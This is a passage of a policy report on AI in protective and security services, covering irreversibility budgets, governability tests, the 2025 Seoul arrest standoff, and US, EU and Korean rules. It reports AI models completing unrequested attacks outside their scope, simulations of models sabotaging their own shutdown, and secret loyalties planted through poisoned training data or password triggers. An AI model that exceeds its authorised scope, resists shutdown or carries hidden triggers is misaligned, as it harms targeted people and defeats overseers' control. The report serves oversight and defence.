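
Sahoo writes that most of these failures have no counterpart in older automation. Human employees, however, often misread orders or pretend to comply with them. Protective services already have supervisors for that reason, but an agent can send messages far faster than a supervisor can read them.

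The paper proposes a budget for irreversible steps. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and when the running total reaches a set limit, the agent must stop and ask. In the paper's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, while the group has a budget of 25. The group therefore has to stop once its members have used an average of about 3.1 each, even if none has reached its own limit. The running total catches a series of small steps that each look harmless.

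Sahoo also scores control by taking the lowest of six measures instead of their average. At the worst moment in the scenario, someone has fed the drones false sensor data and one drone only partly obeys a correction. The six values are then 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. Their average, 0.78, would lead only to closer monitoring, while the lowest value, 0.58, restricts the drones to actions they can reverse. Using the lowest value is sensible because an agent that ignores its orders is not even partly under control, however well it understands them.

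Measuring these things is the difficult part. The score requires a number for how far the agent's understanding of an order differs from what the officer meant, and the officer may not have known exactly what she meant. The paper also suggests small test corrections that look like routine orders, but an agent might obey all of them and still resist a large correction that conflicts with its main task.

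### Testing whether people can stop it

The Pentagon's principles for AI include being "governable". Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, take this to mean that the agency using a model can still disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. Governability therefore differs from reliability, which is whether the model behaves as intended. An unreliable model can still be governable if its users notice the problem and can switch it off.

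Pistillo and Stix propose two kinds of test. Scheming evaluations test whether a model pursues its own goals while hiding them, for instance by disabling its monitoring or deliberately doing badly in a test. In control evaluations, testers assume that such a model has gone undetected and measure whether the surrounding safeguards would still prevent harm. Human testers play the part of the model and try to get past the safeguards. The result is reliable only if the testers are at least as good at this as the model would be, and if the safeguards work at least as well in use as in the test.

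The paper recommends that agencies decide in advance how many failures they will accept, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. But it concedes that nobody can yet identify a precise safe threshold, and that no test can guarantee that a model is reliable. The paper draws on the work of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming and so has a professional interest in more such tests, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

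Tests in 2026 suggest that AI acting outside its limits is a practical concern. The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* covers results published in September by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In simulated networks, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

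Comparing two models can't establish that more capable models are harder to control, because the two may also differ in their training data, in how OpenAI taught them to respect limits, and in other ways. The rate of completed attacks also depends on both how often a model attempts the attack and how often it succeeds. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and the older one succeeded about a fifth of the time while the newer one nearly always did, the results would look much like the published ones, even though the newer model was no more likely to try to exceed its scope. Its higher success rate would still make it more harmful to the people whose networks it attacked.

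Counting attempts separately from successes and comparing several equally capable models with different training would both help to tell these explanations apart. If some of those models stayed within their limits, that would be evidence that developers can build a model with the same capability that doesn't overreach.

Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is again little evidence about capability in general, but it shows a company withholding a product, at least temporarily, because of a failure of control.

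### What each limit prevents and costs

Narrow permissions stop an agent from using tools and data that its task does not need, even if it misunderstands its instructions or someone tricks it. The software that grants access must enforce the limit, because an instruction not to log in works only if the agent obeys it. Even then, the limit fails if the agent can find a password. The drawback is that an agent limited to public posts will miss a plot in a private group unless a person grants it more access, which takes time and may need a warrant.

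A service can reduce delays from human approval by requiring it only for dangerous steps. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since September 2026, that lets programmers use AI to write code but requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Waiting for a code review does far less harm than waiting for approval to stop an incoming drone. A protective service could apply the same rule to changes in a watch list's match threshold or an interceptor's zone.

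A closed network, like the one behind the South Korean service's chatbot, prevents data from leaving and blocks outside attackers, but it delays software fixes because someone has to bring them in. The Pentagon instruction is somewhat looser, letting developers put non-public information into AI tools only if the tools run on the department's own systems, have its approval and allow officials to audit their use. Neither arrangement stops an agent from doing damage inside the network.

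A stop function limits how long a failure lasts, but only once someone notices the failure. It can't undo completed actions, such as sending an email or netting a drone. Designers also have to decide what the system should do when stopped. An interceptor that cuts its motors will fall on anyone below, so it should fly back to its dock. Switching off a jammer may return control of the drone to its pilot. The safest way to stop an AI agent is to withdraw its access and halt the computer it runs on, without relying on the agent's cooperation. Pistillo and Stix cite simulations in which models tried to sabotage their own shutdown.

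The White House memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a service from a vendor shutting off its defences during an event. It also prevents a vendor that notices a fault from stopping the system without approval, so the agency needs staff who can detect faults and stop the system themselves.

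Staged release starts a system on tasks where mistakes do little harm and gives it more important ones as it performs well. Pistillo and Stix suggest beginning with work that uses unclassified information, such as automating documents, and returning a model to the laboratory if it does something worrying. Meanwhile, the service has to manage without the system's full capability for months. Under Hegseth's memorandum, officials can shorten the wait with temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

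An easy first stage may reveal little about later ones, because an agent that files documents has few chances to exceed its scope. Rare failures also take a long time to find. To be 95% confident that an agent exceeds its scope in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure, in conditions close to those in service. Software can simulate that many runs in a few days, but a team flying a real drone at a real interceptor 20 times a day would need five months.

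## Whose orders the system follows

Requiring a person to approve a system's actions doesn't settle who that person is, and people with a claim to give orders may disagree. South Korea's presidential guards faced such a disagreement in January 2025, when investigators came with a warrant to arrest the suspended president, Yoon Suk Yeol.

### The standoff in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, saying he had to fight pro-North Korean members of the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted unanimously to lift it, and it ended after six hours. Eleven days after the declaration they impeached him, which suspended his powers. By January the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, was acting president, but Yoon was still living in the presidential residence, protected by the Presidential Security Service.

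The Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials obtained a court warrant for Yoon's arrest and on January 3 sent 20 of its staff and 80 police to the residence. The Korea Times (2025) reported that more than ten buses or cars blocked the way and that about 200 guards and soldiers formed several layers of human wall. The investigators got within 200 metres of the building. JURIST's *South Korea officials urge acting president to order security service to execute Yoon arrest warrant* (2025) reports that they gave up after five and a half hours, and that Choi had received a letter asking him to cooperate with the warrant but had not replied.

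Later testimony describes how the order to block the investigators reached the guards. Lee Jin-ha, a former director at the service, told a court that deputy chief Kim Seong-hoon had ordered him to defend the residence at all costs. He understood this as Yoon's order, according to Asia Business Daily's *Former Security Service Official*. Lee Kwang-woo, who ran the bodyguard division, had talked at a meeting about carrying a gun and putting up barbed wire. He later testified that Yoon had said over lunch that the mere sight of armed guards would intimidate the police, but that he himself had heard no direct order to show the guns, Asia Business Daily reports. Yoon's lawyers have denied that he told officials to consider using firearms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Testimony on Yoon's Order to Use Firearms*.

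The service's chief, Park Jong-joon, resigned on January 10 (Claire Lee, 2025, *Impeached South Korea President Yoon's situation grows shakier as his security chief resigns*), and Kim took over. A senior official then posted on the internal bulletin board that blocking the warrant was illegal. Kim had the post deleted, but it soon reappeared.

On January 15 the investigators returned with thousands of police, who warned through a loudspeaker that they could arrest anyone who got in the way. Officers used ladders to climb over the buses, and Yoon was in custody by 10:40 a.m. The Korea Times' *No serious violence seen during warrant execution to detain Yoon* (2025) describes some tussles and shouting but no attempt to stop the investigators by force. Asia Business Daily reports that some guards had stayed on standby inside the residence, others had taken leave, and the rest provided only minimal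 protection for the president himself.

So the guards who refused did so passively. None of these accounts describes them opening the gate or helping the police, but too few were willing to block the road again. It is hard to tell why they changed their minds, because within 12 days the chief, Park, had resigned, a colleague had called the blockade illegal, the risk of arrest had grown and far more police had come. One official said the guards agreed that they could be arrested on the spot for obstruction. An appeals court later attributed the change partly to Park's resignation, which it thought had made the guards more reluctant to resist, according to OhmyNews' *'윤석열 호위무사' 김성훈 전 경호차장 징역 5년*.

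### What the courts found

In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison and ruled that both attempts to arrest him had been lawful. According to Financial News' *Former President Yoon Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison in First Trial* (2026), South Korean law requires the consent of the person in charge before anyone searches a place that holds military secrets, but that person can refuse only if the search would seriously harm the vital interests of the state. The court found that arresting a suspended president would not cause such harm. The judges said that Yoon had turned officials who owed their loyalty to the Republic of Korea into "his private guards".

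In April an appeals court convicted Yoon of further offences and raised his sentence to seven years. The judge said Yoon had deployed the guards "like a private army", Michigan Public (2026) reported. The court found abuse of power and obstruction in the first attempt, and abuse of power again in the second, according to CGTN (2026), even though most guards had stood aside by then. The Supreme Court dismissed his appeal on July 9 (Kim Jeong-hwa, *Supreme Court finalizes a seven-year prison term for Yoon Suk-yeol*, 2026). His lawyers plan a constitutional challenge (Kapoor, *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*, 2026).

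The same day, a lower court sentenced the service's leaders. The court found that Park and Kim knew they were breaking the law, partly because the service's own legal officer had told them repeatedly that they had no basis to block the warrant. It also rejected the argument that blocking the warrant was part of protecting the president. Choi Hye-rin (2026) recounts in *'Blocking the Arrest of Yoon Suk-yeol' Presidential Security Service executives receive prison terms* that the judges defined protection as removing threats to the protected person's life and property, and a lawful warrant is not such a threat.

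Park had argued that he believed the investigators could not enter without his authorisation, and that he had made at most an error of judgement, according to KBS World's *Ex-Secret Service Chief Denies Breaking Law to Shield Yoon from Arrest*. The court said he should have refused Yoon's instructions, according to The Korea Times' *3 ex-presidential security officials get prison terms for obstructing Yoon arrest warrant* (2026). On appeal he admitted everything, and the court cut his sentence from four years to three. That sentence became final in November, as did a two-year sentence for Lee Kwang-woo and a suspended term for a more junior official. Kim has appealed his five-year sentence to the Supreme Court, according to The Korea Times' *3-year prison term finalized for ex-PSS chief for obstructing Yoon's arrest* (2026).

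### The protectee, the chief and the law

On January 3, Yoon and Park wanted the same thing, so a guard could obey both men and still break the law. If Park had listened to his legal officer and told the guards to step aside, they would have had to choose between their chief and their protectee. Choi might have sent another order, but he stayed silent.

The instruction "obey the president" would have been ambiguous for an AI system in charge of the gate, because Choi held the powers of the presidency while Yoon kept the title. "Never open without the chief's consent" would have included the consent requirement in the law on military secrets but omitted the rule on when the chief may not refuse.

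### Software in place of reluctant guards

To block the road, Yoon needed Kim and Park to pass on his wishes, people to park the buses and a couple of hundred more to stand behind the buses. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could free a leader from this dependence. Anyone who seizes power, or keeps it illegally, has so far needed many soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and they could stop him by refusing. Once AI can do their work, he can replace them with systems that don't refuse, and he needs only the few people who control those systems.

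The three researchers see three main dangers. A head of state could openly give government AI a singular loyalty, meaning obedience to one person or a small group, even against the law or other institutions. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into the AI. Finally, a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the related point that governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even a repressive government has needed security forces made up of people, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that automates its guards loses the people who might have refused, even if its only aim was to save money.

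Both works use scenarios to support their arguments about systems more capable than today's. No coup of this kind has happened, and there are good objections to the idea that one is likely.

One objection is that Yoon's blockade was physical. A language model can't park a bus across a road, and a protective service that bought every tool in this report would still need guards at the gate. That is true of most protective work for now, but a leader doesn't have to replace everyone. If remote-controlled barriers and drones could do the work of 190 of the 200 people blocking the road, he would need only ten loyal people.

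Office work is already easier to automate. Yoon also ordered Kim to have records deleted from the secure phones of three military commanders, and Kim passed the order to Lee Jin-ha. The court found that the records were never deleted. An AI system with an administrator's access and a rule to obey its chief could have deleted them in seconds.

Human refusal can also be overrated. On January 3 the guards blocked the investigators even after seeing the warrant, and gave way only once they had reason to fear prison. Software that followed the law might have let the investigators in that morning. This seems the best objection, but it depends on someone choosing to buy such software, and a leader who expects to break the law has good reason to choose an obedient system.

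Other institutions will have AI too. A president with an automated guard might face police, courts and army units with capable systems of their own, and generals may be reluctant to buy weapons that only he can command. These checks on his power are much weaker if one leader controls all the systems.

### Four designs and two warrants

Suppose an AI system runs the gates, vehicle barriers and cameras at a president's residence. In one case, investigators arrive with a real warrant for the president's arrest, and he tells the system to keep them out. In the other, an attacker tries to get the gates opened by sending the system a forged warrant with a message that seems to come from the court. The table shows how four designs would handle these cases.

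| Design | Real warrant | Forged warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the chain of command | The gates stay shut if the chief sides with the president | The attacker has to fool the chief or steal his login |
| Refuse clearly unlawful orders | The system won't help keep the investigators out | The gates may open if the system misses the forgery |
| Require two independent authorities for grave acts | The outcome depends on which acts need two approvals | The attacker has to fool both authorities |
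| Divide systems among agencies and suppliers | Police can work around the guards' system | A deceived agency may send its officers against another |

A system that **obeys the chain of command** is the simplest to build and test, and a chief who gets a strange warrant can telephone the court. But the system is only as lawful as the person at the top. In Seoul, it would have kept the gate shut on both days, because Park and then Kim wanted it shut. The bulletin board and the loudspeaker would not have changed what it did.

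**Refuse clearly unlawful orders.** In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the people the agents work for want otherwise. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that will break the law for its user. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a stricter standard for government in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. They want officials to verify that agents will obey the law before trusting them with government power. The idea is still new, and its supporters describe it as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI in the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

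The system would have to recognise an unlawful order while people are still arguing about the law. Yoon told his guards that the warrant was illegal, and his lawyers disputed both the court's jurisdiction and the agency's power to investigate him. The Supreme Court took until July 2026, about 18 months after the arrest, to settle the matter. The system can't wait that long, so a workable rule would be to treat a warrant as valid unless a court suspends it. The system would then have to judge only whether the document is genuine.

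An attacker can then target the system's judgement of whether an order is lawful, because making a guard's proper order look unlawful can turn the system against the guard. A delay helps the defenders. A real warrant can usually wait an hour while the system checks a digital signature and an officer calls the court on a number already on file, but an attacker is more likely to need the gate open before anyone checks. The delay should be short because it also gives a real suspect time to destroy evidence.

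The designers can also distinguish between refusing and acting. A system can refuse to raise new barriers against the police without lowering the existing ones or unlocking the president's bedroom. The guards who stood aside on January 15 made roughly this distinction. This approach leaves the protectee much safer if the warrant turns out to be forged.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises the technical objection that an agent might obey the law in tests and break it once oversight weakens. Good behaviour before purchase is therefore limited evidence of good behaviour in a crisis.

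**The system should require approval from two independent authorities.** Requiring two approvals to resist the police lets one honest official allow an arrest by refusing, but requiring two to open the gate lets one dishonest official block it. The forged warrant is still a reason to require two approvals for opening the gate, so the designers have to choose people who don't answer to the president, such as a judge and a senior police officer.

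Two approvals help most when the same trick won't work on both people. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of them. If they check the warrant separately, he fools both 1% of the time. If both rely on the same hacked email account, his chance of fooling both is close to 10%. Requiring two approvals can also delay a decision. If each person is reachable 95% of the time, both are reachable only about 90% of the time. That is tolerable for a warrant but would be dangerous for a decision about an incoming drone.

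Requiring a second official to approve an order to resist a warrant does little if that official also wants to resist. In Seoul on January 3, a rule that the chief and his deputy must both agree would have changed nothing, because the deputy was more determined to resist than the chief.

**Governments should divide AI systems among agencies and suppliers.** The investigators eventually reached Yoon because he controlled only one part of the state. The guards had the buses, but another agency had the warrant, and the police had thousands of officers and ladders. If AI systems were split the same way, the guards could, for instance, close the gates but couldn't use the police's cameras to track the approaching investigators. Using several suppliers also limits the damage from a hidden flaw in one supplier's model.

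However, division can bring two armed parts of the state into conflict, each convinced that it is acting lawfully. Such a conflict led to scuffles on January 3. If an attacker forged a warrant, police could arrive in good faith, meet guards who rightly suspect a trap, and start a gunfight that helps the attacker. The agencies would need a quick way to confirm each other's orders.

A service could combine the designs. The system could follow the chain of command in ordinary work and refuse only a short list of grave orders, such as an order to resist a court. It could require confirmation from outside the service before opening the gate on a warrant. This combination would probably have admitted the investigators on January 3 and kept out most forgers, but the service would have more systems to maintain and more people to reach in an emergency.

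### Loyalties that nobody can see

All four designs assume that the system follows the rules its owners gave it. A system secretly loyal to someone else would appear to follow them until that person needed it to do otherwise. For example, the gate system might obey the service for years and then open the gate for anyone whose message contains a certain phrase. The person who planted the phrase could be an employee of the developer, a contractor, a foreign spy or an official who oversaw the purchase.

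Planting a simple trigger may take little effort. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data could make language models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Loyalty is much more complex, because a model would have to judge what its master wants and hide that it was doing so, but opening a gate in response to a password is not much more complicated than producing gibberish.

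Removing a trigger is harder. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training on prompts designed to provoke it led some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

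Audits have had some success. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could inspect its internal workings and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed.

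A protective service that rents a model over the internet is in the same position as the team that failed. To do better, it needs the right to inspect the model and its training data, or an auditor who has that right. The successful teams also had an advantage that a service lacks, because the researchers had asked them to look for a problem in one particular model. That model's goal also affected many ordinary answers, while a loyalty activated only by a password would leave far fewer traces.

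A larger test suggests that the result depends heavily on how the behaviour was hidden. For *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator audit them. The investigator did worse on models that had learned the behaviour from examples than on those that had learned it from documents describing it. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess also made them harder to audit. A competent conspirator would presumably choose the training methods that make a model harder to audit.

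Ordinary testing is almost useless for detecting a password, because a system can pass thousands of tests if none of them contains the phrase. There are 10,000 trillion ways to choose four words in order from a list of 10,000, so testers can't try them all.

A clean audit is still worth having. Suppose a service thinks there is a 5% chance that its system has a secret loyalty, and an audit would detect three in four such loyalties and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 1.3%. The 5% and the detection rate are both guesses, and nobody knows the real detection rate for a loyalty planted by a capable adversary. At a presidential residence, even 1.3% seems too much to accept without a second barrier, such as a lock controlled by a different supplier's system or one that a guard has to turn by hand.

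### Does refusal weaken civilian control?

In a democracy, elected leaders are supposed to command the people with guns. A system that can refuse a president's order seems to take some of that control away from voters and give it to programmers. Military lawyers have long faced the same objection to letting soldiers refuse orders.

American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one bears the risk of being wrong. The presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The exception is narrow because an army whose soldiers all stop to debate the law can't fight or obey a civilian government.

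Since martial law, South Korea has been reconsidering its military law's requirement that soldiers obey official orders. In June 2026 the defence ministry was considering a procedure in which soldiers would first object to an order, so that someone could assess it, and could refuse only in specific cases. Opposition lawmakers fear that soldiers would abuse this right and disrupt the chain of command, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*.

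The government announced a broader change for civil servants in November 2025. It planned to delete their 76-year-old duty of obedience, Asia Business Daily's *From Obedience to Conviction* reported. Officials could refuse an order they had reasonable grounds to think unlawful, and their agencies could not punish them for it, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse unlawful orders*. "Reasonable grounds" is a looser test than "patently illegal", so it would protect more honest officials but also more mistaken ones.

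In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, Yoomin Won says officials who followed their professional ethics prevented a much worse outcome on the night of martial law. But she doesn't want people low in the chain of command to question orders routinely, and would reserve refusal for exceptional cases where an order clearly makes no sense.

Even judges can find it hard to identify those cases. Yoon had ordered a press secretary to tell foreign media that he never intended to destroy the constitutional order. The trial court acquitted him on that charge, holding that the secretary had no duty to check the statement or refuse to send it, but the appeals court convicted him. Two courts with months to think reached opposite verdicts, so a program should not try to settle such a question in seconds. The order to block the warrant was much clearer, because a court had already ruled and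 a lawyer had given advice.

A mistaken refusal by software could also do more damage than one by a soldier. If one soldier misreads the law and refuses an order, the rest of his unit can still carry it out, and he knows he may have to defend his decision at a court-martial. A hundred copies of a model would all make the same mistake at once, and no court-martial would deter them. This is a strong reason to keep the list of refusals short and to test each item on it.

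But a system's refusal doesn't have to be final. If the software won't raise the barriers against the police, the chief can still order his guards to park buses across the road, and they can decide whether to obey. The president keeps the command over people that he had before the service bought the software, but he still needs their consent.

This answer works only while enough people remain who could carry out the order by hand. If the service has replaced them, the software can block the elected government by refusing an order, and if it obeys, a leader can act unlawfully without any person having to cooperate. Keeping some trained guards who can operate the gates therefore helps maintain civilian control, as well as being useful during power cuts.

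### Who can change the rules

The value of a refusal rule depends on who can delete it. Kim took down the bulletin board post that called the blockade illegal, and he would surely have deleted a software rule to the same effect if he had been able to.

A legislature has the best claim to decide which orders a protective system must refuse. The protective service can't be left to decide alone, because its chief owes his job to the president. Suppliers also set rules through how they train a model and which uses they allow, but they are unelected. A legislature can set its rules in a public law without revealing where the cameras are. Technical staff would still have to turn that law into software, so someone outside the service should test whether the software follows it.

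The rules should also be harder to loosen than to tighten. An agency could add a restriction immediately but would have to notify the legislature and wait 72 hours before removing one. Yoon's martial law lasted six hours, so a request to remove a restriction that night would still have been pending when martial law ended. The wait could be harmful if a restriction left the president exposed during an attack. An exception for emergencies would help, but someone other than the president would need to confirm the emergency, because a leader in Yoon's position would declare a false one.

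The Seoul guards had good legal advice. Their legal officer said repeatedly that they could not legally block the warrant, but his superiors were free to ignore him. If no one could have used the barriers against a court officer without his consent, his advice would have counted. But Kim could have replaced him with someone more agreeable, unless the law had denied Kim control over that appointment.

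## Rules and contracts before a system is used

In the United States, most of the rules that a Secret Service AI tool must meet before officers use it come from the White House, not Congress. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets them out for federal agencies in general. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president. His memo, which officials usually call M-25-21, replaced a Biden administration memo in April 2025. Homeland Security, the Secret Service's parent department, was still rating its AI under these rules in July 2026, according to FedScoop.

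The memo tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to manage the risks of its more dangerous uses. It creates no rights for the public, so if an app misidentifies a guest, the guest can't sue the agency under the memo for skipping a test. A later OMB director could replace the memo without a vote in Congress.

### Deciding whether a tool is high-impact

Suppose the Secret Service wants to extend Sentry, its face-scanning app, from 25 officers to the whole Uniformed Division. The strictest parts of M-25-21 would apply to the app only if it is high-impact AI, meaning that its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

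Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Most protective tools seem to fit at least one of them:

| Tool | Presumed high-impact use |
|---|---|
| Sentry | Biometric identification in law enforcement |
| Helix | Searching for faces in public places; tracking private vehicles over time |
| Threat analysis | Social media monitoring; risk assessments of individuals |
| Weapons scanner | Detection of weapons |
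| Net interceptor | Active defence, or moving aircraft, that could seriously injure people |
| Chatbot that searches old records | Probably none |

An agency can rebut the presumption that a tool is high-impact. An official who thinks the tool doesn't meet the definition explains why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The tool then counts as "determined not high-impact" and needs none of the extra safeguards. Officials usually argue that the output only supports a person who decides on other grounds.

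The Secret Service would have a weak argument for this when Sentry matches a face, even though its officers always use the app with other information. If the app links a man at the fence to an open threat case, that link is probably why the officer detains him, whatever else she checks. The memo's phrase is also "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one.

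### What the inventories show

Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with a risk rating for each. In January 2026, Homeland Security rated 51 of its active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department therefore determined that nearly half of the 97 uses rated or presumed high-impact were not high-impact.

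One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE only produces standardised addresses, and that these aren't a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. But an address can determine which home officers go to, so a mistake could badly affect a stranger. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the definition sets "a pretty high definitional bar".

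The department also lowered some ratings under the Biden administration's rules, which used the categories "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) found that the department first put 33% of its 2024 uses in those categories and ended with 20%. FedScoop reported that, in the July 2026 update, Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without explaining why. M-25-21 generally requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination and the reason for it.

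The inventories are much less informative about protection. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security listed a single Secret Service AI use, compared with 75 at Customs and Border Protection and 27 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Secret Service may have had others, because the list left out sensitive uses, national security systems, most research, and unmodified commercial products that staff use for routine work. The language model that the agency sought from OpenAI in 2023 could have fallen under several of these exceptions.

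A year later, Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses across the department, including 86 in law enforcement, of which 35 were high-impact. Neither Nextgov nor FedScoop gives a separate count or rating for the Secret Service, and the Sentry agreement dates from May, after the January list came out. According to Nextgov, the department's inspector general also found that it had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system.

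Even when an inventory lists a tool, it may give little information about it. New America found that the 2024 inventory had no answers in 90% of cases to questions about adverse impacts, differences between demographic groups and appeals. Outsiders can use an inventory to learn which tools to ask about, but it is poor evidence that anyone has tested them.

### From a pilot to a shutdown

The Sentry pilot may be exempt from most of the safeguards. Vought exempts a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still follow the safeguards where it can.

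This exemption makes sense because an agency can't learn how a tool works in the street without trying it there. But the memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, and being misidentified in a pilot is no better than being misidentified in regular use. If 25 officers each scanned ten people a day for six months, they would scan about 45,000 faces.

If the agency then deployed Sentry as a high-impact tool, it would have to follow seven practices:

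- It tests the app before deployment in a way that reflects real use. If the vendor won't share its code, the agency can run its own photographs through the app and check the answers.
- It writes an impact assessment covering the app's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who didn't help develop the app comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
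- It keeps checking the app for errors and for changes in how officers use it.
- It trains officers to interpret the results.
- It provides suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- It gives people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- It lets users and the public comment, where appropriate.

These practices would probably catch a very careless deployment, but they set no minimum accuracy. An agency could measure a high false match rate, disclose it in the assessment and deploy the app anyway, if an official accepted the risk. The reviewer also works for the agency whose project he is reviewing.

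The oversight rule allows for fast systems. Vought notes that requiring human approval would be impracticable for an automated safety mechanism that has to act immediately. A net interceptor might qualify, though the agency would still have to decide who supervises it and who is accountable for its mistakes.

A chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The officer can't delegate the decision. Since the memo treats a whole department as the agency, the decision on a Secret Service tool seems to belong to Homeland Security's chief AI officer, not to Chris Kraft, who has that title at the Secret Service.

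A protective service could plausibly seek a waiver of a safeguard that might help an attacker. But it may not need one, because phrases such as "where appropriate" already let it keep the details of an interceptor out of a public consultation.

If a high-impact tool doesn't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using it. For a drone defence, stopping safely could mean waiting until a rally is over. The agency must also plan to reassess a tool after a significant modification, which includes a major change in where or why officers use it. Moving Sentry from embassy gates to protest marches would surely be such a change.

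The memo gave agencies a year, until April 3, 2026, to show that their high-impact tools complied, so an agency could use a tool for months before it had to meet the requirements. ICE began using Mobile Fortify, the immigration app whose infrastructure Sentry shares, in May 2025. The inventory rated the app as high-impact in January 2026, but FedScoop reported that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plan and had not set up a fail-safe or an appeal process.

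### National security systems

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of national security systems. By law, these include systems used for intelligence activities, military command or weapons, and systems that hold information classified for defence or foreign policy reasons. Other policies, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, apply instead.

The Secret Service is not one of the intelligence agencies that the memo excuses from the high-impact practices, so any exemption depends on whether the particular system is a national security system. The app that an officer holds up at a fence is hard to describe as one, while a classified program that combines intelligence reports about a foreign assassination plot probably is one. Helix may be somewhere in between. The agency published a privacy assessment for it, which the law doesn't require for national security systems, so it probably doesn't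 treat the cameras as one. This is weak evidence, though, because agencies can publish assessments voluntarily.

This gives agencies an incentive to run face searches inside classified intelligence systems. An agency that does so may avoid the high-impact practices, the public inventory and the published list of waivers, even though the same search is no less likely to produce a false match there.

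### Europe and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act are statutes, so an official can't replace them with a memo. But both contain exemptions for national security.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. The Act therefore applies to a camera system that police use both to guard a minister and to find burglars. This matters because police forces guard many European leaders. In Germany, for example, the Federal Criminal Police Office protects members of the federal government. Governments may still argue that a system used only to guard leaders is exempt as a national security system.

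Where the Act applies, it generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places. The exceptions are finding certain victims and missing people, locating suspects in listed serious crimes, and preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. National law must permit the use, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve it first. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request fails, they must stop and delete the data.

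A search for one man who has threatened to shoot the chancellor at Saturday's rally could meet these conditions. A system like Helix would have more difficulty meeting them, because approval must be limited in time, place and the people sought, while Helix monitors the same pavements every day. A close-up scan like Sentry's may fall outside the ban if the person cooperates, since the ban covers identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance.

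The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act also imposes duties on high-risk systems, including most police face recognition, that cover risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can relax this for police. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. In late 2026, European police therefore have to obey the limits on live searches but not yet the duties for high-risk systems.

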